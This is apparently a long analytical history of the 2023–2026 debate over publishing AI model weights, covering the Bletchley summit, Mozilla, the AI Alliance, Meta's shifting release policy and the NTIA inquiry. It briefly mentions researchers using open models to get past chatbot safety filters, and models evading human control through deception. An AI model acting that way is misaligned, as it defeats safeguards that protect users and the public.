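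Tang is a better example than Schneier of someone who held both views. Schneier's signatures suggest that he held both, but he later explained on his blog that when he signed in May he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

By the autumn Schneier was openly critical of the people who had organised around extinction. He and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote *AI Risks*, which ran in the *New York Times* before Schneier posted it on his blog, Schneier on Security, on 9 October 2023. They divided the people arguing about AI into three factions. "Doomsayers" such as Hinton and Bengio fear that AI will kill or enslave everyone, "reformers" such as Buolamwini fight the discrimination and exploitation that AI already causes, and "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China, sometimes sincerely and sometimes for money.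 Schneier and Sanders mostly sided with the reformers. They called the debate "a contest about control and power" and wanted people to infer speakers' motives from their language.

The factions they describe do not match the two sides of the dispute over open weights. They hardly mention open models, and they say that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, like Altman, was pushing for regulation that would protect the leading companies from start-ups. Within a month, Schneier had signed the Mozilla statement alongside Meta's chief AI scientist and its head of AI research. Reformers who distrusted Meta's motives could still welcome its decision to publish weights.

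The essay is also too quick to infer a person's policy from their faction. Schneier and Sanders proposed an AI "public option", a publicly directed project that would compete with private companies, by analogy with public health insurance. Bengio, whom they counted among the doomsayers, had proposed something similar to the Senate in July, when he asked for public funding and independent non-profit laboratories. Schneier and Sanders also linked the fear of extinction to an ideology that values the far future over people alive today. A reader commented under the post that many forecasters now expected human-level AI within about ten years, so people could worry about it for their own sake.

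### Open models at Bletchley

The British government's papers for the summit were cautious about open release. One, which advised companies on safety, noted that developers have significantly more ways to deal with misuse when they offer a model through a controlled interface than when they publish it, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Another, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), predicted that open models would keep improving but stay behind the best closed ones. Openness advocates had some part in the preparations. Arvind Narayanan was among the reviewers of the main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, along with Bengio and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep advanced AI under human control.

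Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's best-known product, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text mentions neither open models nor concentrated power.

The delegates did discuss both in closed sessions on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the chairs' short summaries of eight roundtables, and several bear on openness:

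- The group on unpredictable advances, under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, granted that open models help research and transparency. It added that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release, which it thought a particular concern for misuse, and asked for an open discussion of the balance.
- The group on national policy had both licensing and open-source models on its agenda. Its summary mentions neither.
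- The group on international policy expected the number of countries with frontier systems to rise quickly, and observed that open-source models can spread fast.
- The group on the role of scientists wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought a model's size should matter. It also warned against repeating the concentration of power seen on the internet.

According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Yi told reporters that his generation of computer scientists had gained much from open operating systems such as Linux, but he wondered whether that way of working could continue for very large and unpredictable models. He saw real benefits in openness but doubted they would outweigh the uncertainty.

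The computer scientist Wendy Hall gave Politico a similar two-sided account, in a newsletter that the British open-technology group OpenUK (2023) reproduced. She said there had been "no real consensus" at her roundtables. The case for open source seemed to her "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun", but "if you ban open-source, then all the power goes to the big companies". Hall was weighing the same two dangers that had divided LeCun and Tegmark, and had not decided between them. Her second remark concerns a complete ban, which the main proposals of 2023 did not include. A rule covering only a few exceptional models would move less power to the large companies, though it would still cover the models that mattered most.

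British politicians sounded friendlier to openness than the summit papers. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, cited start-ups that had built on open source and become worth billions within months, and he wanted "a very high bar" for any restriction. At the AI Fringe, a parallel event, Peter Cihon of GitHub said regulators should look at how risky a use is and treat open and closed models alike. He also proposed assessing marginal risk, the test that he and Sayash Kapoor's group would set out three months later. Amanda Brock of OpenUK complained that people at the party conferences had told her open source needed regulating but could not tell her what open source was.

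On the second day, governments and companies reached a voluntary agreement that states should test the next generation of models before release. The UK government (2023) listed Meta and Mistral among the participating companies, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The agreement was the most practical common ground of the two weeks, and testing before release matters more when a model's weights will be published, because nobody can recall them. But the participants did not settle what should happen if a developer wanted to publish the weights of a model that had done badly in testing.

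Participants at the Bletchley summit postponed the question of openness. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives it one sentence, in a list of more ambitious policies to return to at later summits. According to the summary, open models might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including transparency about safety techniques. The second day's instalment of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) does not mention open models.

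Tegmark was more optimistic about a different dispute, the one between people who fear extinction and those who focus on the harm AI does now. He said at the summit that "this debate is starting to melt away", in remarks quoted in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. People worried about loss of control, he said, had realised that they needed those warning about immediate harms as allies to get any safety standards at all. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was the sort of ally he wanted on safety standards. She chaired the roundtable on AI's effects on society, which described threats to democracy and human rights as "existential". But she had also signed the Mozilla statement, which publicly put her on the other side from him over open models.

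### Mozilla's "third way"

Open-science advocates became more specific after the summit. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a blog post of 7 November, offered a middle course between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear". It proposed governing AI through well-designed regulation, open markets and open source.

The section on markets shows that Mozilla did not expect published weights alone to break up concentrated power. It asked governments to enforce competition law immediately and to adopt rules that restrain dominant firms before they do damage. It pointed out that Google and Amazon had already invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Mozilla also conceded that companies could misuse open source to consolidate their own power.

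It welcomed President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which asked officials to gather views on open weights, and criticised the summit for relying on companies to regulate themselves. It rejected licensing for large language models, citing Kapoor and Narayanan's view that licensing would increase concentration and might worsen the risks of AI.

Mozilla was less careful about misuse. It claimed in its post that internet history shows proprietary technologies to be "just as likely" to suffer abuse as open ones. Even if that is true in general, it does not hold for altered sexual images, where Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues later found a considerable marginal risk from open models.

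Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, went further the next day in evidence to a forum of US senators. In *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), he asked for binding rules on AI and said that small firms and open-source developers should not be exempt. He argued, however, that restrictive licensing would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". He wanted lawmakers to treat a small non-profit laboratory differently from a large company that publishes models as part of its business strategy, and to avoid liability rules that would scare off volunteers.

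Surman also disagreed with LeCun, who had signed the same statement, about where regulation should apply. He told the senators to be sceptical of claims that the law should cover only the companies that put AI into products. He imagined a mental-health company that adapts a laboratory's model into a chatbot, which then gives harmful advice. Some faults, such as bias or a tendency to invent facts, come from the original training, and the laboratory is usually better placed to correct them than the company using its model. He therefore wanted duties on developers too, whereas LeCun had said a week earlier that he opposed regulating development.

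On this point Surman was closer to Bengio than to LeCun. He and Bengio both wanted binding rules and liability for model developers, and regulators with real expertise. They disagreed about licensing. Surman proposed "minimum criteria of responsible release" for every project, open or closed, and distinguished this from banning open source because of "hypothetical future harms". He did not say what the criteria would be or whether a very capable model could fail them. If it could, his scheme would sometimes have the same result as Bengio's, and they would disagree about how often that should happen and who should decide. Otherwise, the criteria would not restrict the models Bengio feared most.

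Surman cited a case in which researchers used open models to develop a way past chatbots' safety filters, which also worked on popular closed chatbots. He counted this as a safety benefit of openness, because outsiders had exposed a weakness the companies could then address. The example shows why people found the effect of openness on safety hard to assess, since a catastrophic-risk group could cite the same research to show that open weights give attackers something to practise on.

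The quarrel on X resumed later in November over the European Union's AI Act, and Cédric O of Mistral, a former French minister, joined in against Tegmark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, took Tegmark's side in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*. He urged his readers to lobby for strict rules if they did not want "big tech to run the world". LeCun had opposed strict rules for the same reason.

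Surman had warned the senators that some companies used talk of openness as "a facade" for their own interests, and that not everything labeled "open" deserved the label. Within a month Meta, which employed two of the statement's best-known signatories, joined IBM in launching the AI Alliance to promote open development.

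## The AI Alliance and the commercial interests on each side

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. The closed laboratories already had their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Because there were companies on both sides, the dispute could appear to be about money, with the talk of catastrophe and monopoly as a pretext. If that were true, people's views on open weights should match their commercial interests and change when those interests change.

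### What IBM and Meta launched

The Alliance's 57 founding members promised to "support open innovation and open science in AI". According to the launch announcement on its website, they would build safety tests and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, develop open models for science and for many languages, encourage a wider choice of AI chips, and train students. They would also produce material to inform policymakers about "precision regulation". IBM had used that phrase for years to mean regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Jeremy Howard and Yann LeCun wanted roughly the same approach. Howard's research group, fast.ai, was a founding member of the Alliance.

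The founders planned a governing board, a technical oversight committee and member-led working groups, but had settled little of this by the launch. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reported that IBM's head of research, Darío Gil, was still working out the governance, which might lead to a separate non-profit. A safety working group had already begun to meet, and the organisers planned another on public policy and advocacy, according to TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI*.

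The Alliance had also not decided what "open" meant. Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, said it did not yet have a view and would set up a working group to form one. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that Raghavan wanted standards for different grades of openness. That was a reasonable aim, but without a definition the Alliance could not tell any member that its model failed to qualify. Joining did not commit a company to publishing anything, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in his launch statement that members could make progress together "whether models are shared openly or not".

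OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon did not join the AI Alliance. Gil complained that a "very small number of institutions" had dominated the past year's conversation about AI, and when Weiss asked which ones, he answered, "You know who." Mozilla, EleutherAI and LAION were also missing from the Alliance, the largest organisation on the openness side, although they had argued for open models more persistently than most of its member companies. IBM and Meta may never have invited the three groups, or the groups may have declined.

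### Who had something to sell

Of the 57 founders, 25 were companies and about 20 were universities or university institutes. The rest were public agencies, research bodies, charities and a hospital.

Most of the companies could expect to earn money if more people ran their own models. Someone who downloads a model must find hardware to run it on, whereas a customer who pays for ChatGPT uses whatever chips OpenAI has chosen. AMD, Intel and Cerebras sold chips, and Dell sold servers. Together AI rented out computing power for open models, and LangChain made software for building products on top of any model. IBM sold a wide range of services to large businesses. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) thought IBM might benefit a lot if other members adopted its chips, cloud and software, but was "very skeptical" about what those members would gain.

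The universities had no such products. Their researchers needed weights for experiments that hosted models do not allow. This need was both a professional interest and the scientific reason for openness. Some universities also had financial ties to the founders. Gil said IBM had committed about $100 million over five years to AI research at universities. NASA, another member, had worked with IBM on an open model for satellite data.

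Companies can benefit from this kind of funding even if it changes no one's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who studied industry influence on American AI policy in 2024, that companies can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". With such support, a professor who has always believed in open science may speak more often and to more officials without saying anything insincere. The public may hear an argument more often because a company profits from it, but this does not show whether the people making it believe it.

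### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, the day after Dario Amodei testified to the Senate. The table compares the Forum with the AI Alliance.

| | AI Alliance | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | IBM, Meta and 55 others | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Who could join | Companies, universities, public agencies and non-profits | Developers of leading models that showed a strong commitment to safety |
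| Main work | Open models, software, chips, training and safety tools | Safety research, common safety practices, and sharing information about risks |
| Planned governance | Governing board and technical oversight committee | Executive board, with an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds |
| Policy work | Working group on policy; a separate advocacy association from 2025 | Collaboration with policymakers, but no lobbying, by its own account |

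Few organizations could meet the Forum's membership rules. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition excluded every released model. In practice, a member had to be able to build one of the world's most capable models, which kept out universities and volunteer groups such as EleutherAI.

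Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Frontier Model Forum perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum's *Our mission* states that it does not lobby, although member companies fund it and their representatives sit on its board. The members can still lobby themselves. The founding announcement does not propose licensing or mention open weights.

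Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, together with Amazon. To join, it had to show that it was building leading models and took safety seriously, but the entry rules did not require it to stop publishing weights. In a statement the Forum published, Clegg presented the move as a continuation of Meta's work on a "safer and open AI ecosystem". Meta now belonged to both the Forum and the AI Alliance, and evidently saw no contradiction. Membership is therefore weaker evidence of a company's beliefs than the launch coverage suggested.

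### Why giving models away suited Meta

On an earnings call in early 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's commercial reasons for releasing open models. The company publishes general infrastructure, such as its Llama models, and keeps its specific products proprietary (Meta, 2024, earnings call transcript). He expected outside developers to make the models safer and cheaper to run. If other companies standardised on Meta's software, Meta could more easily build their improvements into its own products. Openness also helped it recruit researchers, who like to publish. He added that other open models would exist anyway, so there were "mostly advantages to being the open-source leader" (Constellation Research, *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source*).

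Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising. Fortune (2024) reported that Llama ran the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and the tools that write text for advertisers. If a competitor downloaded Llama, Meta still had its users. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a free alternative of similar quality would force them to cut prices. Fortune (2025) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research "like it does for closed providers".

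Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, gave TechTarget what he called the "cynical" interpretation of the Alliance. He said Meta had missed its chance to be at the forefront of AI and was getting others to join it. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing and may gain allies.

The reasons Zuckerberg gave investors show that Meta's support for openness was conditional. They would stop applying if Meta began to sell access to its models, or if it built one so good that sharing it would help competitors more than it helped Meta. They don't show that he was insincere about openness. An executive who is spending billions of dollars on models and giving them away has to tell shareholders how they benefit, just as he has reason to talk about freedom and innovation to the public.

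The closed laboratories had equally clear commercial reasons for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was, for the moment, a more important reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4. He expected that to change, and predicted in the same interview that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had written about becoming less open in a 2016 email, before OpenAI had anything to sell, so he did not invent his fear of open release to protect GPT-4. By 2023 he had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy.

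### False claims of openness

Critics on the openness side objected that Meta was taking credit for an openness it had not delivered. The Open Source Initiative had already rejected Llama 2's "open source" label, and Lazzaro cited a paper from that summer that called the claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". She suspected that Meta, which had not met the usual standard of open source, was helping to found an alliance that would write a new standard.

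The "open source" label matters because developers earned its reputation with ordinary software, whose published source code anyone can inspect and fix. Outsiders could not inspect Llama 2 as fully without its training data. The weights were still useful to people worried about dependence on OpenAI, even if "open source" was the wrong name for them. The label matters more when a law gives open-source developers lighter duties, because a company that stretches the definition then also escapes regulation.

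In August 2023, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker went further in "Open (For Business)", questioning whether even genuine openness would spread power. A revised version appeared in *Nature* the following year. The researchers accepted that open AI can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend a system. But building a large model requires computing power, enormous datasets, people to label and filter the data, and software frameworks. A few large companies control much of this, and publishing the weights does not give those resources to anyone else.

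The most original part of Widder, West and Whittaker's argument concerns software frameworks. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, which Meta created, or TensorFlow, which Google created. Both are free and open, but they bring the two companies compatible work from outside developers and recruits who already know the tools, much as Zuckerberg told investors. The three researchers concluded that openness alone will not produce competition or democratic control, and that companies can use the language of openness both to entrench themselves and to argue against regulation.

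In their critique, Whittaker and her co-authors asked for other measures, such as competition enforcement, to achieve what people expected from openness. They were not arguing for closed models, and Whittaker would have trusted a licensed OpenAI no more than Meta.

The critique is right about who can build a leading model. Meta expected to spend as much as $40 billion on capital investment in 2024, which no group of volunteers can match. The critique is less persuasive about people who only want to use a model. By November 2024, Llama models had been downloaded more than 600 million times, and those copies worked whatever Meta decided later. Howard's argument relied on this independence, but much of LeCun's rhetoric about democracy also seemed to promise a say over the next model.

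### What would prove regulatory capture

LeCun accused the closed laboratories of lobbying for rules to protect themselves. His accusation rested on George Stigler's 1971 theory that some industries welcome strict regulation because it keeps competitors out. Licensing fits the theory, since OpenAI could afford compliance costs that a volunteer group could not.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, set a stricter test, under which capture has occurred only if industry influence brought about a policy that goes against the public interest. A company's support for a rule from which it would profit is not enough to show capture, because the rule might be good for the public too, or officials might have wanted it anyway. On this definition, the closed laboratories had not captured American policy by the end of 2023, because Congress had not passed a licensing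 law.

The companies might still have been trying to use strict licences to protect themselves, as LeCun alleged. Draft clauses that a company supplied, or private requests that contradicted its public statements, would be better evidence of an attempt. Wei and colleagues found reports that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. This is the opposite of the contradiction LeCun alleged, since a company that wanted protection from strict licences would have no reason to weaken them in private.

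In early 2024 the team interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of them thought AI companies were not yet seeking such protection because they had not worked out how to make money from their products. Another said that talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps newcomers out.

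A rule against publishing weights would take powerful free models away from thousands of small firms that could never have trained their own. Closed laboratories could gain from such a rule even if it did not stop any competitor from training a leading model.

Regulatory capture includes rules that are too weak, so companies on the openness side can be guilty of it too. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to stretch the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, who had criticized the technology industry while in government and later lobbied for a provision that would spare Mistral. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would donate to political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided" regulation. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of capture accusations that served the accuser's interests, including statements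 by LeCun, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz.

Seventeen interviews, mostly with Americans, can establish what well-informed people suspected but not what companies asked for in private meetings. Still, they give some reason to doubt that the catastrophic-risk groups wanted rules because of a plot to shut out competitors through licensing.

### Who paid the policy staff

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering officials towards speculative catastrophes and licensing and away from harms that AI was already causing, and that this would benefit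 the leading laboratories. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had sat on OpenAI's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it chose fellows for their expertise and did not tell them which policies to support. Open Philanthropy was already funding research on AI catastrophe in the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT. This timing also counts against a purely commercial explanation, because such funding would have been a slow and indirect way for its donors to enrich the laboratories.

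Reporters established who was funding the fellows, which voters and legislators had good reason to want to know. They did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor. The stronger objection is that the funding is undemocratic, because a rich man who sincerely fears extinction can place people who may share his priorities in the offices that write the law, while someone who fears discriminatory algorithms but has no fortune cannot. This objection holds even if everyone involved was honest. But the funding is weak evidence that money rather than belief moved the risk side, since the donor seems to have been paying for something he believed in.

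Companies on both sides of the dispute over open weights also paid for staff in Senate offices. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows there through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, companies that publish models and companies that sell access to them could both expect to benefit from funding fellows.

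### What Meta did when its interests changed

Meta's later conduct is the best available test of how far its support for openness depended on its business. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On 8 April 2026 Meta announced its new flagship model, Muse Spark, but did not release the weights. People could use it only through Meta's own products or a controlled interface.

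Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta changed its policy again. It released Muse Glimmer with downloadable weights and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were getting close to the American frontier, Fortune (2026) reported. He asked the US government to remove obstacles for American developers. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* pointed out that Meta's main rivals increasingly earned their revenue by controlling access to their best models, so the essay was also an attack on their business.

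Zuckerberg's stated principle doesn't easily explain these reversals, because the danger of control by a few companies was as great in April as in August. Safety could explain the closed release, but the models of August 2026 were more capable than those he had worried about the year before, so something else must have changed. Meta said its independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases, which may have been part of it. The commercial explanation fits better. Meta could have closed its flagship because it hoped to earn money from it, and reopened because it was still struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But since this explanation can account for either decision afterwards, it would be more convincing if somebody had used it to predict one.

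The episode also supported part of what Widder, West and Whittaker had argued. Developers who had built their products on Llama had no influence over Meta's decision to withhold its successor. They could keep their old copies or switch to a Chinese model. The existence of several publishers, some in another country, protected them more than the goodwill of any one publisher.

Catastrophic-risk groups objected to Meta's return to openness, but their objections went beyond the release of weights. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to pause the development of advanced AI, according to Fortune. A pause would have hurt OpenAI and Anthropic at least as much as Meta. His institute had also asked for one in March 2023, so its position did not change with the fortunes of the closed laboratories.

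### The Alliance without Meta at its head

The Alliance grew beyond its founders' dispute with OpenAI. In June 2025, when it had more than 180 members, it became two non-profits, one for research and education and one for advocacy on open-source AI. The AI Alliance (2025) announced that a representative of Meta would co-chair both boards with IBM's Anthony Annunziata. In April 2026 its website still listed Meta's representative as "To be announced". By mid-August the leadership page listed no seat for Meta, and Annunziata was the only member of the advocacy association's board. Meta may have remained an ordinary member, but it no longer visibly led the organisation it had helped to start.

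LeCun had left Meta by then to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs. On 8 April 2026, the day Meta announced its closed flagship model, he became the Alliance's chief science adviser and helped launch Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions in many countries to train a large open model together. Each institution would keep its own data and could build its own version of the shared model. In its announcement, the Alliance acknowledged that open-weight models had widened access, but that the companies that made them still decided what data to use and what the models were for.

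This criticism from the AI Alliance, which Meta had co-founded, was close to the one Widder, West and Whittaker had made of open AI in 2023. The Alliance's plan resembles LAION's proposal for a public laboratory, except that participants would pool computing power they already have instead of asking governments for a new centre. The Alliance has not yet shown that it can produce a leading model this way.

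At the launch, LeCun said that "a handful of private entities" should not control AI through proprietary products. He had told Max Tegmark the same thing in October 2023, while he was working for Meta. He still has a commercial stake because he chairs an AI company, but he kept this opinion after leaving Meta, whose interests were supposed to explain it. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he campaigned on the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio was a university professor when he asked the Senate to restrict powerful models. Commercial interest explains much of what Meta did between 2023 and 2026, but much less of why these three scientists disagreed.

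## 2024: three attempts to write rules for open weights

Between late 2023 and the autumn of 2024, officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento worked on rules for open weights. The US Commerce Department held a public inquiry, the European Union completed its AI Act, and the California legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. These negotiations are better evidence of what each side would accept than open letters like Mozilla's, because lawmakers have to decide which models a rule covers and what developers must do. People could sign a letter without agreeing on those details.

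### The weights clause in Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. In section 4.6, he recognised that publishing the weights of a powerful model could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" (Federal Register, 2023). He did not restrict publication, but gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on the removal of safeguards, the benefits for research, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international measures.

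The clause concerned "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of weights and perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts obtain biological or other mass-casualty weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, since users might remove them.

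The definition covered the main fears of the catastrophic-risk groups, but it left out smaller models, some of which were already causing harm. Many image generators have fewer than 10 billion weights, including ones that people used to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of weights.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the inquiry, published its questions in February 2024. The Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), raised the concentration of power, which Biden's clause had not mentioned. NTIA wrote that innovation could suffer if only a few organisations had access to foundation models, and that open models could help people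 resist authoritarian governments. It also asked about the falling cost of fine-tuning, which makes it easier to adapt a published model for harm. The public had until 27 March to reply.

### The first Columbia Convening

In February, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics had brought together more than 40 people from open-source companies, non-profit laboratories and civil-society groups to work out what "open" should mean for AI. Sixteen of them wrote up the results, and none listed an affiliation with a catastrophic-risk group. The meeting was therefore a chance for the openness side to settle its own position.

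Basdevant and colleagues divided an AI system into parts that a developer can open separately, rather than producing a definition. A model consists of datasets, code and weights, each with further parts. The chips and software libraries that run the model lie beneath it, and the product that people use, with its interface and any filters, lies on top. For each part, a developer also chooses a licence, documentation and safeguards.

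The participants agreed that safety "must be a core consideration", a stronger commitment than any in Mozilla's statement the previous autumn. But they thought nobody could judge safety by examining only the model, because much depends on how and where people use it. For example, the developer of an open chatbot can add a separate filter that screens its answers.

This is a good reason to regulate chatbots as well as models. A hospital that downloads a model will probably keep the filter, but the filter offers little protection against deliberate misuse because a criminal will leave it out. Mozilla and Columbia addressed safety directly at a second meeting that November.

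Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, cited the meeting in their submissions to NTIA. They used the shared vocabulary it gave them to argue that officials were focusing too narrowly on weights.

### The March letter

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology also organised *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, the letter that civil-rights groups and academics sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 25 March. Communications Daily's *Groups Tell NTIA to Seek Diverse Agency Input for AI Consultation* (2024) named some of the signatories, from Fight for the Future, a digital-rights campaign, to the Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies.

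The signatories had in mind export controls, which require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. In December 2023 Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, had said that his staff were discussing large language models. A developer cannot keep weights published on the internet out of particular countries, so export controls on them would have amounted to controls on publication. Officials had a reason to consider such controls because the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and CSET pointed out that a rival country using a published model can skip the initial training, the stage that needs the most computing power.

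*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* argues that broad export controls might be impractical, could hurt small firms that could not afford to deal with a licensing system, and could make safety testing harder. It adds that they might be unconstitutional, since American courts had treated encryption source code as protected speech in the 1990s and 2000. Weights are long lists of numbers that no person can read, so it is unclear whether judges would apply the same reasoning to them.

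The signatories' demands were moderate and did not include a permanent right to publish every model. They wanted officials to restrict openness only on clear evidence of marginal risk, to target particular harms, and to consult the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science as well as national security. They also asked for better standards for testing and releasing open models.

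Mozilla (2024) was less conciliatory in its own announcement, accusing companies that cited misuse as a reason for secrecy of having "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". It summarised the letter as a call to regulate AI applications more than models. Four months earlier, Mark Surman had warned senators against relying on that approach alone.

### What the catastrophic-risk groups told NTIA

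The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned since the 2000s about losing control of AI, told NTIA that current AI systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks, because they were not capable enough (MIRI, 2024). By contrast, the activists outside Meta's office six months earlier had called the company's existing models fundamentally unsafe.

MIRI objected to relying on this for future models. Its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) says that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or rule out unexpected ones afterwards. Since a developer cannot withdraw published weights, MIRI wanted robust evaluations to establish beforehand that release was safe.

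The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, urged the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to get better at forecasting when highly capable AI would arrive and to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The number of models covered by the second recommendation would depend on who defined "high-risk."

On the other side, EleutherAI told NTIA that restricting open weights would have significant drawbacks and comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thought open models could help countries that have historically had less access to knowledge. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, joined a coalition that defended open AI as a protection for civil rights. In Stanford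 HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), scholars asked officials to apply the marginal-risk test.

MIRI and the signatories of the March letter agreed on more than these submissions might suggest. MIRI did not claim that the models of early 2024 were catastrophically dangerous, and the signatories accepted that openness could sometimes make risks worse. They disagreed about which side should bear the burden of proof, and the side that bears it will usually lose when the evidence is poor. MIRI wanted developers to show that a powerful model was safe to publish, whereas the signatories wanted the government to show that publishing it was dangerous.

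Both sides also doubted that computing power was a good measure of danger. A fixed limit becomes too strict if cheaper computing lets ordinary developers exceed it, and too lax if better methods produce dangerous models with less computation. NTIA later gave an example of the second problem. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests, though only the older model was large enough to meet the definition in Biden's order.

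### NTIA recommends monitoring

NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considers restricting publication, monitoring open models, or leaving them alone and perhaps promoting them with subsidies. It recommends monitoring. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were justified at the time, or that they would never be justified.

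NTIA accepted the openness side's test of marginal risk, and said the government should consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It warned that a ban would make it harder to gather the evidence officials lacked. It also doubted that American restrictions would achieve much if other countries kept publishing similarly capable models.

But the catastrophic-risk groups also got some of what they wanted. NTIA kept open the option of restricting future models, up to a complete ban on releasing them. It wanted audits of closed models, mandatory if appropriate, because today's closed models indicate what open ones will be able to do later. It also recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before their weights were published, which was close to what MIRI had requested. NTIA did not say that a developer would have to withhold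 a model that failed.

The plan depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model acquiring an ability and an open model matching it. For each danger, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare a response. They would have to act before the runway ended, because a release cannot be undone.

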